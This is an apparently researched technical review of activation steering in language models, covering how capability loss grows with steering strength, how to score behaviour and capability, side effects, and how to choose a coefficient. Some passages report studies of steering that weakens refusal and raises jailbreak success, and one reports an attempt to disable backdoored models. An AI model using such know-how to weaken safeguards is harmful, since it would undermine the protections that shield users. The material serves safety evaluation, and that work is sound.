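The claim that weak steering reduces capability only slightly rests on experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version, which Meta had trained to be safe, towards harmful and racist ones. They built the vectors from 128 contrasting pairs, using the direction along which the pairs' differences varied most, and added them at a range of layers. To measure alignment, they gave the models 100 harmful instructions and tested whether the models agreed with 100 racist statements. Alignment followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and a coefficient of 2.5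 was enough to reverse the model's usual behaviour in all four cases.

Using the same vectors, they tested 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects: international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. The probability of the correct answer was highest near r = 0. As r moved away from zero, the probability fell slowly at first and eventually approached 0.25, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They judged the loss at r = 2.5 to be "still not too great". The chat model's scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, also peaked near r = 0 and fell along a roughly parabolic curve.

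These results support the shape of the curves better than the constants. Wolf and colleagues plotted the curves by fitting Δλ and λσβ to the results. The fits gave 0.5 to 3 for Δλ, while direct estimates from the token scores gave 0.1 to 0.4. For λσβ, the fits gave 0.33 to 0.66 and the direct estimates gave 0.1 to 0.4. They attribute the gap in Δλ to alignment changing mostly within a narrow range of strengths, where the separation is larger than average. An engineer could not have predicted the right coefficient from the direct estimates. The random-noise assumption had better support, because the changes in score on the MMLU questions followed an approximately bell-shaped distribution whose spread grew in proportion to r.

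The smooth curve for harmful instructions also averages over abrupt changes. The model always chose its most probable next token, so at any strength it either complied with an instruction or refused it. The average changed gradually because the model's response switched at different strengths for different instructions.

Small losses in token probability compound over long answers. In the extension of the theory to several tokens, the probability of a particular answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If steering lowers each token's probability from 0.99 to 0.98, the probability of a given 100-token answer falls from 0.37 to 0.13. Accuracy need not fall as far, because many wordings of an answer can be correct, but this compounding may help explain why Raj's interventions reduced performance more on multi-step mathematics than on multiple-choice questions.

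### The loss itself in a simplified model

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive the loss itself for small pushes, rather than a bound on it. They use a model much simpler than a real one, in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and training has exactly reproduced the next-token probabilities in the data. They measure capability by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

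For each token z they define M(z), which compares its probability after examples of the concept with its probability after the contrasting examples. It is the average logarithm of the first minus the average logarithm of the second. Steering with the difference of means adds rM(z) to the token's score, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. For small r, cross-entropy then rises by

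½ V r²

where V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities and averaged over contexts. If two tokens are equally likely and have M = 1 and M = −1, V is 1 and a push of 0.2 raises cross-entropy by 0.02. If both have the same M, the push changes nothing. Capability is therefore lost where the vector favours some plausible next tokens over others.

The loss has no linear term because the perfectly trained model's cross-entropy is already at a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. This fills the gap that an upper bound leaves, but only under the simplified model's assumptions.

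Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven language models on a million tokens of web text and consistently found that cross-entropy followed the predicted U-shape around a coefficient of zero. At large coefficients it levelled off. Language models rescale the final activation before computing the scores, so when the coefficient is very large, the output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. With a vector for joy and a coefficient of 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". As the coefficient increased towards that level, the probability of most related tokens rose, then fell as a few others became dominant. Steering is useful only before the prompt stops affecting the output, and the quadratic formula holds only near the lower end of that useful range.

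Average cross-entropy can also be at a minimum when cross-entropy on individual tasks is not. A weak push could then make arithmetic worse and fiction better, both in proportion to r, with the two effects cancelling in the average.

### When the best strength is zero

If the gain grows linearly with the strength of the push and the loss grows quadratically, the best strength is always above zero. Suppose that a push of strength r removes 12r percentage points of the unwanted behaviour and loses 3r² points of accuracy, and that the engineer values both kinds of point equally. The net benefit is 12r − 3r², which is 9 at r = 1, peaks at 12 at r = 2 and returns to zero at r = 4. In general, a gain of gr and a loss of cr² give a best strength of g/(2c). Weaker pushes remove more of the unwanted behaviour per point of accuracy lost, with four points removed at r = 1 and forty at r = 0.1.

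This changes if the steering direction is correlated with capability. For example, a hallucination vector might also contain some of the model's tendency to state facts it has learned. Subtracting the vector would lower the scores of correct answers on most questions, instead of raising them on some and lowering them on others. The linear parts would no longer cancel, and the loss would become kr + cr². The best strength is then (g − k)/(2c), or zero if k ≥ g.

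With k = 6 in the example, the best strength falls from 2 to 1 and the net benefit from 12 to 3. With k = 12, every push does more harm than good. The effect is greatest when only a small capability loss is acceptable. If the limit is three points, a purely quadratic loss allows r = 1, which removes 12 points of the behaviour, while k = 6 allows only r = 0.41, which removes 5. Pushing more gently also no longer makes the capability loss negligible relative to the benefit, because steering removes at most g/k = 2 points of behaviour per point of accuracy lost.

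An engineer can look for a linear term by measuring capability at a small steering strength r and at −r. A quadratic loss is the same at both, while a linear one changes sign. If accuracy falls by four points at r = 1 and rises by two at r = −1, the linear part is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points and the quadratic part is (4 − 2)/2 = 1 point. Wolf and colleagues' HumanEval scores were not symmetric around zero, which could reflect a linear term.

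### Activations that the later layers have not learned to handle

The random-noise theory starts at the final activation and doesn't explain what happens in the layers before it. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for those layers. During training, a layer's activations concentrate in a limited region of activation space, which the paper calls the activation manifold, and the later layers learn to process activations from that region. A small push keeps an activation in or near the region, but a large one moves it somewhere activations rarely fell during training, so the later layers process it unreliably.

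Xu and colleagues describe this with a validity-decay function. D(r) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the later layers can still process the steered activation. For r ≥ 0 it is

D(r) = (1 + (r − r₊)²/L)^(−p)

Here r₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far the push can go beyond that point before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Negative strengths have their own three constants, because a push may leave the region sooner in one direction than in the other.

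Two quantities depend on D. To measure them, Xu and colleagues give each question two reference answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Preference is the logarithm of the odds of the first against the second. Utility is the logarithm of the odds that the model writes either of them instead of something else. They model preference as (sr + t)D(r) + u and utility as wD(r) + b, where s measures how well the push aligns with the concept and t, u, w and b are further constants. For L = 4, p = 1, s = 1 and w = 3, with the other constants at zero, the values are:

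| Strength r | Validity D | Preference | Utility | Probability of either reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Utility falls slowly at first, as in the quadratic theories. Unlike in those theories, preference peaks at r = 2 and then declines, so a push beyond that strength weakens the intended effect as well as reducing capability. In the bound of Wolf and colleagues, alignment keeps rising towards 1 without a peak. Bas and Novak's trait scores rose and then fell as the coefficient grew, which fits validity decay better.

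Xu and colleagues fitted the two formulas to measurements on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. Scaling the weight changes from fine-tuning gave similar curves, so the trade-off is not specific to adding vectors. But the utility formula has eight adjustable constants, so it could closely fit almost any smooth curve with a single peak.

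Xu and colleagues also tested how well curves fitted on training questions predicted results on held-out ones. The utility curves for steering vectors still explained 98% or 99% of the variation on average, except for difference-of-means vectors in Qwen, where they explained 78%. The preference curves were less accurate, explaining 53% to 88% on average. For one difference-of-means vector, the fitted preference curve predicted the results less accurately than a constant would have.

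Even good predictions would not prove the explanation, because Xu and colleagues never measured how far the activations were from the manifold. Their utility measure is also narrower than capability, since it only tracks whether the model still tends to write one of two given answers. A model could do that and still lose its ability to do arithmetic. The formula for utility assumes that the steering direction barely overlaps with the utility direction, which rules out a direct linear loss. Even so, utility sometimes rose slightly under a weak push.

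*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of moving activations outside the region where they normally occur. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28, the average activations for the seven possible answers lie in order around a loop. A straight line from one day to another cuts across the inside of the loop, where activations do not normally occur. They replaced the model's activation with 50 points along this line, and separately with 50 points along the loop.

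Along the loop, the most probable answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs were from those the model produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total distance was 0.93 along the straight line and 0.34 along the loop. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the distance was on average 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curved path.

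This is causal evidence, since both paths had the same endpoints and only the route differed. However, the experiment used narrow tasks with an obvious geometry, and nobody has mapped a comparable curve for flattery. It also stayed between two normal activations, whereas a strong steering vector can push an activation past all normal ones, where the later layers may do even worse. Leaving the region of normal activations is probably not the only source of damage, as a long push can also change an activation's length and redirect the model's attention to other tokens.

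### One vector, four tasks

In all these theories, the coefficient sets how strongly the model shows one effect. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents a vector for which this is false. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space and that the distance along a direction represents a concept's intensity. Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector that can be added at four different strengths. At each strength, it steers a language model for a different task and no other. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also learned two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third one.

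The simplest interpretation is that the later layers turn pushes of different lengths along the same line into different changes at the final layer. This conflicts with the first theorem's assumption that a stronger push produces a longer final change that still separates aligned from misaligned answers. It also means that good results at coefficients of 1 and 3 do not guarantee a good result at 2, for either the behaviour or capability. The result with two vectors raises the same problem for suppressing flattery and hallucination together, because testing each vector separately may not predict the effect of their sum.

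Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Ordinary difference-of-means vectors have much smoother effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the share of responses showing a concept mostly followed a smooth S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most probable next token and the text degenerated. Hewitt argues that a vector built to have four effects is no less natural than an average of activations, and that his result is relevant to normal practice because vectors learned by gradient descent steer better while preserving quality. If they do, the vectors an engineer would most like to use are also the ones least certain to behave smoothly. He recommends relying on strong evaluations instead of on linearity. For steering, this means testing the exact coefficient that the model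 will run with.

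## Measuring the behaviour, the lost capability and the side effects

An engineer judges an operating point by comparing the steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts. The comparison has to cover the unwanted behaviour, capability, and other behaviours the vector may have changed by accident. Every available score measures only part of a model's output, and some cannot detect the kinds of damage that steering causes.

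### Scoring the behaviour

The score that takes the least compute is the probability of one of two fixed answers. The engineer writes a question for which "(A)" shows the behaviour and "(B)" does not, runs the model once and reads the two probabilities. The score changes smoothly with the coefficient, so it can show a small effect even when the more probable answer stays the same.

However, it covers only two tokens. Suppose that strong steering leaves a probability of 0.03 on "(A)" and 0.01 on "(B)", with the rest on unrelated tokens. Dividing by the sum of the two gives 75% for "(A)". A model with 0.75 on "(A)" and 0.25 on "(B)" gets the same score, although the steered model would hardly ever give either answer. Recording the sum as well as the ratio shows the difference.

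A model's answers about a behaviour can also differ from how it behaves. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models at the same strength while the models either answered a questionnaire about risk or performed a risk-taking task. They compared nine ways of building the vector and found that largely separate directions control what a model reports and what it does. An engineer who relied on the questionnaire could therefore suppress reports of the behaviour without suppressing the behaviour itself.

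A classifier can score free text instead. The simplest kind searches for set phrases, such as "I cannot help with that", and counts every response without one as compliance, including garbled text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that phrase matching counted roughly twice as many successes as a trained classifier on the same steered outputs from a small Gemma model. A trained classifier is more accurate on text like its training data, but heavily steered text may look quite different from that data.

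The third option is a judge, a second language model that reads each response and rates it against a written definition. A judge can recognise flattery in any wording, but it needs an extra model call for every response, and its ratings depend on the definition. Scores from different judges, or from one judge with different instructions, are not comparable.

A judge also needs a category for unreadable text. The judge in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) sorted responses to harmful requests into safe, unsafe and non-comprehensible. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses were flattering before steering, and that afterwards 12 are flattering, 48 are ordinary and 40 are unreadable. A judge with only two categories would report a fall in flattery from 40% to 12%. Adding a third category would show that 40% of the responses are now unreadable and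 that 20% of the readable ones still flatter the user.

### Scoring capability

The usual tests for lost capability are MMLU for knowledge and GSM8K for reasoning. Either can show a loss only if the unsteered model does well on it. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, report that Gemma 2 2B scored zero on GSM8K before any steering, mainly because it did not put its answers in the required format. Steering could not lower that score, so the lack of change doesn't show whether steering harmed the model's mathematical ability. When they graded the format more leniently, the steered and unsteered versions performed comparably.

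A model's score can fall without the model losing knowledge. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered with 100% accuracy. When the researchers added a sentence expressing harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Suppressing a single feature related to refusal brought it back to 93%, so the model still had most of the knowledge, and the drop came mainly from refusal. A steering vector that makes a model more likely to refuse could lower its MMLU score in the same way. The fix would then be to use a direction that induces less refusal, whereas lost knowledge would call for weaker steering.

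To measure instruction following, the engineer can use requests that a short program can check, such as a limit of 100 words or an answer in three numbered points. Judges can score responses to less precise requests, but the scores depend on the criteria in the judge's prompt. The judge in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, rates only whether a response is on the topic of the instruction, so a response that ignores the requested length can still get full marks.

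Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen between four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured.

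On a fixed text written by people, a rise in perplexity means that the steered model predicts ordinary language less well. On text the model generated, perplexity measures how predictable that text is. Low values are not always good, because a model that repeats one phrase or answers everything with the same refusal also produces very predictable text. Goyal and Daumé measured perplexity on responses to neutral instructions because a stock refusal to a harmful request could get a low perplexity and look fluent.

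Judges can rate fluency directly. The *AxBench* judge gives 0 for incomprehensible or repetitive text, 1 for noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 for almost perfect text. It is instructed to ignore relevance, completeness and coherence with the wider context, so coherence over a whole answer needs a separate rating. For example, a well-written paragraph that contradicts the previous one can still get a 2.

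### Level test scores and broken answers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to eight billion parameters by steering them. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoors across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction from a probe built on six questions worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor would not normally know its trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

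One reason is that many multiple-choice tests compare only the probabilities of the answer letters. Suppose the unsteered model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.70 and the other three 0.10 each. After strong steering, the correct letter has 0.04, the others have 0.02 each, and unrelated tokens share the remaining 0.90. The correct letter still ranks first among the four, so the test score doesn't change. But if the model sampled its answer from these probabilities, it would start with an unrelated token 90% of the time.

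Answer length also matters, because small losses per token compound over a long answer but hardly affect a single-letter answer. An intervention that acts only after the user's prompt, as in contrastive activation addition, changes very few activations before the model gives a letter but hundreds in a long answer.

One of Goyal and Daumé's results fits this pattern. They used ReFT-r1, which learns its vector by gradient descent, to make Qwen2.5 7B rely more on text supplied with a question. MMLU accuracy was 62% before steering and 63% after, while the perplexity of the model's responses to neutral instructions rose from about 3.8 to about 14.8. GSM8K accuracy fell by only three points, from 19%, so a written mathematics test would have given little cause for concern either. High perplexity can come from unusual wording as well as from broken text, so someone has to read a sample of long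 responses to interpret a rise like this.

### What a single combined score hides

*AxBench* combines three judge ratings, each from 0 to 2. C measures how clearly the response shows the intended concept, I measures how well it relates to the instruction, and F measures fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

For ratings of (2, 1, 2), the score is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If one rating is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the score is set to 0, the value it approaches as that rating shrinks.

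| Ratings (C, I, F) | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 1.33 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 1.33 | 0 |

With an arithmetic mean, an incomprehensible response could still score well if it mentioned the concept often enough. The harmonic mean prevents this, but it gives very different results the same score. An unreadable response (2, 2, 0) and a good answer on which steering had no effect (0, 2, 2) both score 0. A score of 1.5 can mean a faint effect, a partly irrelevant answer or clumsy prose, and each needs a different adjustment. To suppress a concept, an engineer also has to redefine C so that 2 means the concept is absent. Otherwise, responses that show the unwanted behaviour will score higher.

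The order of averaging matters too. Two responses rated (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) each score 0, so their average score is 0. If the engineer averages the ratings first, the result is (1, 2, 1), which scores 1.2. That score is misleading because neither response had both the concept and readable text.

None of the three ratings tests whether a response is correct, so a fluent, relevant answer with the right tone and a false date gets the top score on each. Goyal and Daumé object that this kind of benchmark requires models to work a concept into the text even where it makes no sense, and has no clear measure of what should stay unchanged. A combined score makes it easy to rank many operating points, but the engineer needs the separate ratings and a capability test to choose between the best few.

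### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is the extent to which an intervention changes only its target. Goyal and Daumé divide it into three kinds. General specificity means keeping fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means keeping a closely related, desirable behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests when the target is over-refusal. Robust specificity means keeping that related behaviour when the inputs change, for example when someone tries to defeat it. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, only two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

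The main experiment steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. It tested five methods on four instruction-tuned models with two to eight billion parameters, using 256 training examples. The coefficient was chosen to give the largest gap, on 100 validation examples, between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones.

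They measured control specificity with plainly harmful requests, and robust specificity with the same kind of request combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The classifier Llama Guard 2 scored how harmful the responses were. The table shows the results for the difference of means when the training examples included refusals of harmful requests. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

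| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

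Steering reduced over-refusal in all four models and mostly preserved safety on plain harmful requests, but safety under jailbreaks fell by 15 to 28 points. Jailbreak safety fell in all 20 combinations of the five methods and four models, by 5 to 30 points. An engineer who ran only the tests in the first three score columns would probably have approved most of these interventions.

Goyal and Daumé conclude that general capability largely survived, because only one of the 20 combinations showed a statistically significant loss. This is too generous for anyone working within a fixed limit on capability loss. Llama 3.1 8B lost seven points on MMLU in the table, more than the largest loss Raj allowed. A loss that isn't statistically significant on 500 questions may still be real.

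Explicitly protecting refusal did not solve the problem. Partial orthogonalisation, one of the five methods, builds separate directions for false and true refusals and removes the overlap between them before ablating the false-refusal direction. With this method, safety on plain harmful requests stayed within five points of its original value in all four models, but safety under jailbreaks fell by 9 to 25 points. For the other methods, adding refusals of harmful requests to the training examples made little difference.

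The second experiment, which needed no adversary, steered models to answer from the text supplied with a question, even where that text contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, the text might name Duke as the winner of the 1994 American college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. With the difference of means, Qwen2.5 7B gave the answer in the supplied text 80% of the time, up from 55%. Its accuracy without any supplied text hardly changed, from 42% to 40%. But when the text was on a related topic but irrelevant, such as a sentence about the 1996 championship, accuracy fell from 25% to 4%. Accuracy with such text fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. The vectors seem to have made the models rely on supplied text whether or not it answered the question.

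To explain the loss of safety, Goyal and Daumé projected activations onto the two dimensions in which they varied most. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one did. A vector that increases compliance throughout the region around harmless requests would then increase compliance with jailbroken requests too. This explanation is plausible, but the projection leaves out most of the dimensions, and harmless and jailbroken requests may be easy to separate in those.

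The same experiment also shows why the behaviour itself should be tested on unfamiliar prompts. One steering vector, learned directly by gradient descent, raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmless requests by four points on the dataset used to build it. On a different dataset of harmless requests, it lowered compliance by 21 points, worsening over-refusal there.

### How steering one safety behaviour changes others

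Steering sometimes harms a related behaviour that an engineer would not think to check. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured side effects on 17 datasets in seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five methods to reduce hallucination, reduce bias, or make the model answer harmful requests. After each intervention, they tested the model on everything the intervention had not targeted.

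They summarise the side effects as entanglement, the root mean square of the changes on the datasets outside the target area:

√[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)²]

Here yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets. If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by ten points, entanglement is √(100/4) = 5. If all four scores rise by five points, entanglement is also 5. The engineer therefore has to look at the individual scores to tell improvements from losses.

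Reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2% whatever the target. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. The worst loss on a social behaviour was 76%. Testing only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes.

Some side effects were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma choose left-leaning statements more often and Llama right-leaning ones. Making a model answer harmful requests lowered its scores on sycophancy but, with one method, made Llama and Qwen less likely to distort a user's opinion when rephrasing it. In Qwen, reducing bias in questions about stereotypes sometimes increased agreement with openly toxic statements. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to the side effects in another.

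Siu and colleagues also divide the improvement on the target behaviour by entanglement. Like other combined scores, this ratio can be misleading, because it is high when a small improvement comes with a very small side effect. One method reached 8.7 when reducing bias in Qwen, among the highest values in the study, even though improvements in bias were always below 20%. Entanglement cannot be negative, so a negative ratio means that the target behaviour got worse.

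A check that takes little compute can eliminate many bad candidate directions before the full tests. It measures how much steering changes the next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are a token's probabilities before and after steering. If a model gives two tokens 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.02 when steering changes this to 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.51 when steering changes it to 0.9 and 0.1. Siu and colleagues discarded directions that changed the probabilities too much on neutral instructions. Without this check, the target behaviour often changed more, but entanglement more than doubled in many cases. The check covers only the first token after the prompt, so it cannot replace reading longer answers.

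### Ordinary vectors and resistance to misuse

Refusal is worth testing separately even when steering targets an unrelated behaviour. Li and colleagues built contrastive activation addition vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, hallucination and openness, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector, steering raised the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe response by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were usually below 15 points on plain requests and larger when the requests included simple jailbreaks. In one case, a vector for self-awareness raised the share in Qwen2.5 14B from 4% to 42%.

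The name of a behaviour was a poor guide to how its vector affected safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models less safe, as one might expect, since both make a model more agreeable. But a vector for coordinating with other AI systems and one for opposing LGBTQ rights both made models safer.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between the steering vectors and a refusal direction. They computed this direction for each model as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, then measured its cosine similarity with each steering vector. Models became safer when steered with vectors that pointed partly along the refusal direction and less safe with vectors that pointed partly against it. For one type of jailbreak, this similarity explained between 85% and 91% of the variation in how strongly the vectors changed safety in five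 of the models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

Even a small overlap can matter a good deal, and the larger models were more sensitive to it. A difference of 0.1 in cosine similarity corresponded to a change in unsafe responses of 3.7 points per unit of coefficient in Llama 2 7B and 19.3 points in Qwen2.5 32B.

To test whether the overlap causes the change, Li and colleagues applied directional ablation to the steering vectors, removing the refusal component from each one before adding it. If the overlap were the whole cause, this should have eliminated the effect on safety, but it reduced the effect by only 15% to 25% on average in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed component. Vectors that overlap with the measured refusal direction may also overlap with the others,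 which would explain why the overlap predicts the effect well although removing it prevents only a small part of the effect. Cosine similarity with refusal is therefore useful for flagging risky vectors, but removing the overlap does not make them safe.

A vector's overlap with refusal also affects harmless requests. In Qwen models, increasing the coefficient of the self-awareness vector reduced false refusals, while increasing the coefficient of the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights raised them sharply. A vector that appears to make a model safer may only be making it refuse more requests of every kind. Subtracting a vector to suppress a behaviour reverses the effect of the overlap. A sycophancy vector points against refusal, so subtracting it pushes the model towards refusal and could cause over-refusal.

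*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports the same danger for vectors built entirely from benign data, for goals such as reducing refusals of harmless requests or improving structure, truthfulness and reasoning. Jailbreaks succeeded with them more than 80% of the time on standard benchmarks. According to the paper, steering moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones and, relatedly, made the model more likely to begin with an affirmative or structured phrase. Safety training depends heavily on the first few tokens of a response, so a vector that makes a helpful opening more likely can weaken refusal even if it contains nothing related to harm.

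### A minimal set of tests

The following tests check for the failures above with modest effort. The engineer runs them on the unsteered model and again with steering at the exact coefficient intended for use, because Hewitt showed that one vector can have unrelated effects at different strengths. In the examples, the behaviour to suppress is flattery.

1. Count flattering, ordinary and unreadable responses in free text, using prompts from at least two sources. Fixed answers can change without the behaviour changing, and an improvement on familiar prompts can reverse on others.
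2. Repeat that count with a random vector of the same length. If flattery falls by as much, the chosen direction has no special effect on it.
3. Ask for feedback on good work as well as bad. A model that no longer praises anything has lost a related behaviour that ought to survive.
4. Repeat the feedback test with a user who argues, gives irrelevant information or claims to be an expert. Related behaviours often survive ordinary prompts and fail on harder ones.
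5. Run a multiple-choice knowledge test and count refusals separately. The test is cheap and easy to compare across operating points, but withheld answers can look like lost knowledge.
6. Run a test of multi-step reasoning on which the unsteered model scores well. Errors can accumulate over a written solution, and a model that starts near zero has nothing to lose.
7. Generate several hundred tokens in response to neutral instructions with checkable requirements, rate fluency and coherence, and read a sample. Short answers and stock refusals can hide broken text.
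8. Measure refusal of harmful requests, with and without prompts from a public jailbreak benchmark, and of harmless requests that resemble them. Almost any vector may overlap with refusal, in either direction.
9. Check a few behaviours with no obvious link to flattery, including political and moral judgement. These changed more than reasoning did in Siu and colleagues' experiments, and the direction of the change differed between models.

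## Choosing the strongest push a capability budget allows

To choose a steering coefficient, an engineer measures the behaviour and several capabilities at a range of coefficients, discards every coefficient whose capability loss might exceed the budget, and takes the most effective of the rest. In November 2026, Raj applied this procedure to contrastive activation addition, then checked each choice on held-out questions.

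### Separate questions for choosing and for testing

The best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Suppose that four coefficients each lower accuracy by exactly three points, but every measurement is off by about one point in a random direction. On average, the best-looking of the four will appear to lower accuracy by only two points. Reporting that figure makes the intervention look safer than it is. Measuring the chosen coefficient again on new questions removes this bias.

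Raj divided his examples of each behaviour into three parts, for building the vector, choosing the operating point and testing it. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 examples, while corrigibility, the smallest set, had 204, 68 and 68. To protect capability, he used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Each had about 1,500 questions for choosing the coefficient and another 1,200 to 1,500 for the final test.

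He chose the layer only by its effect on the behaviour. For each candidate he added the largest increase in the behaviour at any positive coefficient to the largest decrease at any negative one, and took the layer with the highest total. This suits a study of steering in both directions, but only the decrease matters to someone who wants to suppress a behaviour. Suppose steering at layer 12 can raise flattery by 30 points or lower it by 5, and steering at layer 14 can raise it by 10 or lower it by 20. Layer 12 has the higher total, although layer 14 can lower flattery four times as much.

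### Picking a coefficient from a sweep

The behaviour score B(α) is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, out of the two answers offered. When the aim is suppression, the gain from a coefficient α is

G(α) = B(0) − B(α)

For each benchmark k, the accuracy with steering minus the accuracy without it gives a change ΔA_k(α). Raj compared the budget with a lower confidence bound on this change, L_k(α), which allows for the limited number of questions. To compute it for a benchmark with 1,500 questions, he drew 1,500 at random with repeats allowed, keeping the steered and unsteered results for each question together, and calculated the accuracy change in that sample. He did this 10,000 times and took the lower end of the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The lowest bound on any benchmark is

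C(α) = min L_k(α)

A coefficient α is allowed under a budget ε if C(α) ≥ −ε. The rule selects the allowed coefficient with the largest G(α). Zero is always allowed, so the result can be no steering.

In this invented sweep, an engineer wants to suppress flattery. All figures are in percentage points, and each benchmark column gives the measured change with its lower bound in brackets.

| Coefficient | Fall in flattery | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Lowest bound |
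|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 4 | −0.1 (−0.8) | +0.1 (−0.7) | −0.2 (−0.9) | −0.9 |
| −1 | 9 | −0.5 (−1.6) | −0.3 (−1.5) | −0.9 (−2.1) | −2.1 |
| −1.5 | 13 | −1.2 (−2.7) | −0.8 (−2.4) | −2.0 (−3.6) | −3.6 |
| −2 | 12 | −2.4 (−4.2) | −1.9 (−3.8) | −2.9 (−4.8) | −4.8 |

With a budget of one point, only −0.5 and zero are allowed, and the engineer chooses −0.5. With three points, the engineer chooses −1. The measured losses at −1.5 are all below three points, but the HellaSwag bound of −3.6 means the true loss could well exceed three. With five points, every coefficient is allowed, and the engineer chooses −1.5 because −2 removes less flattery.

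Using the lowest bound stops a good result on one benchmark from hiding a loss on another. This mattered in Raj's experiments because the benchmark with the lowest bound varied between models. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three.

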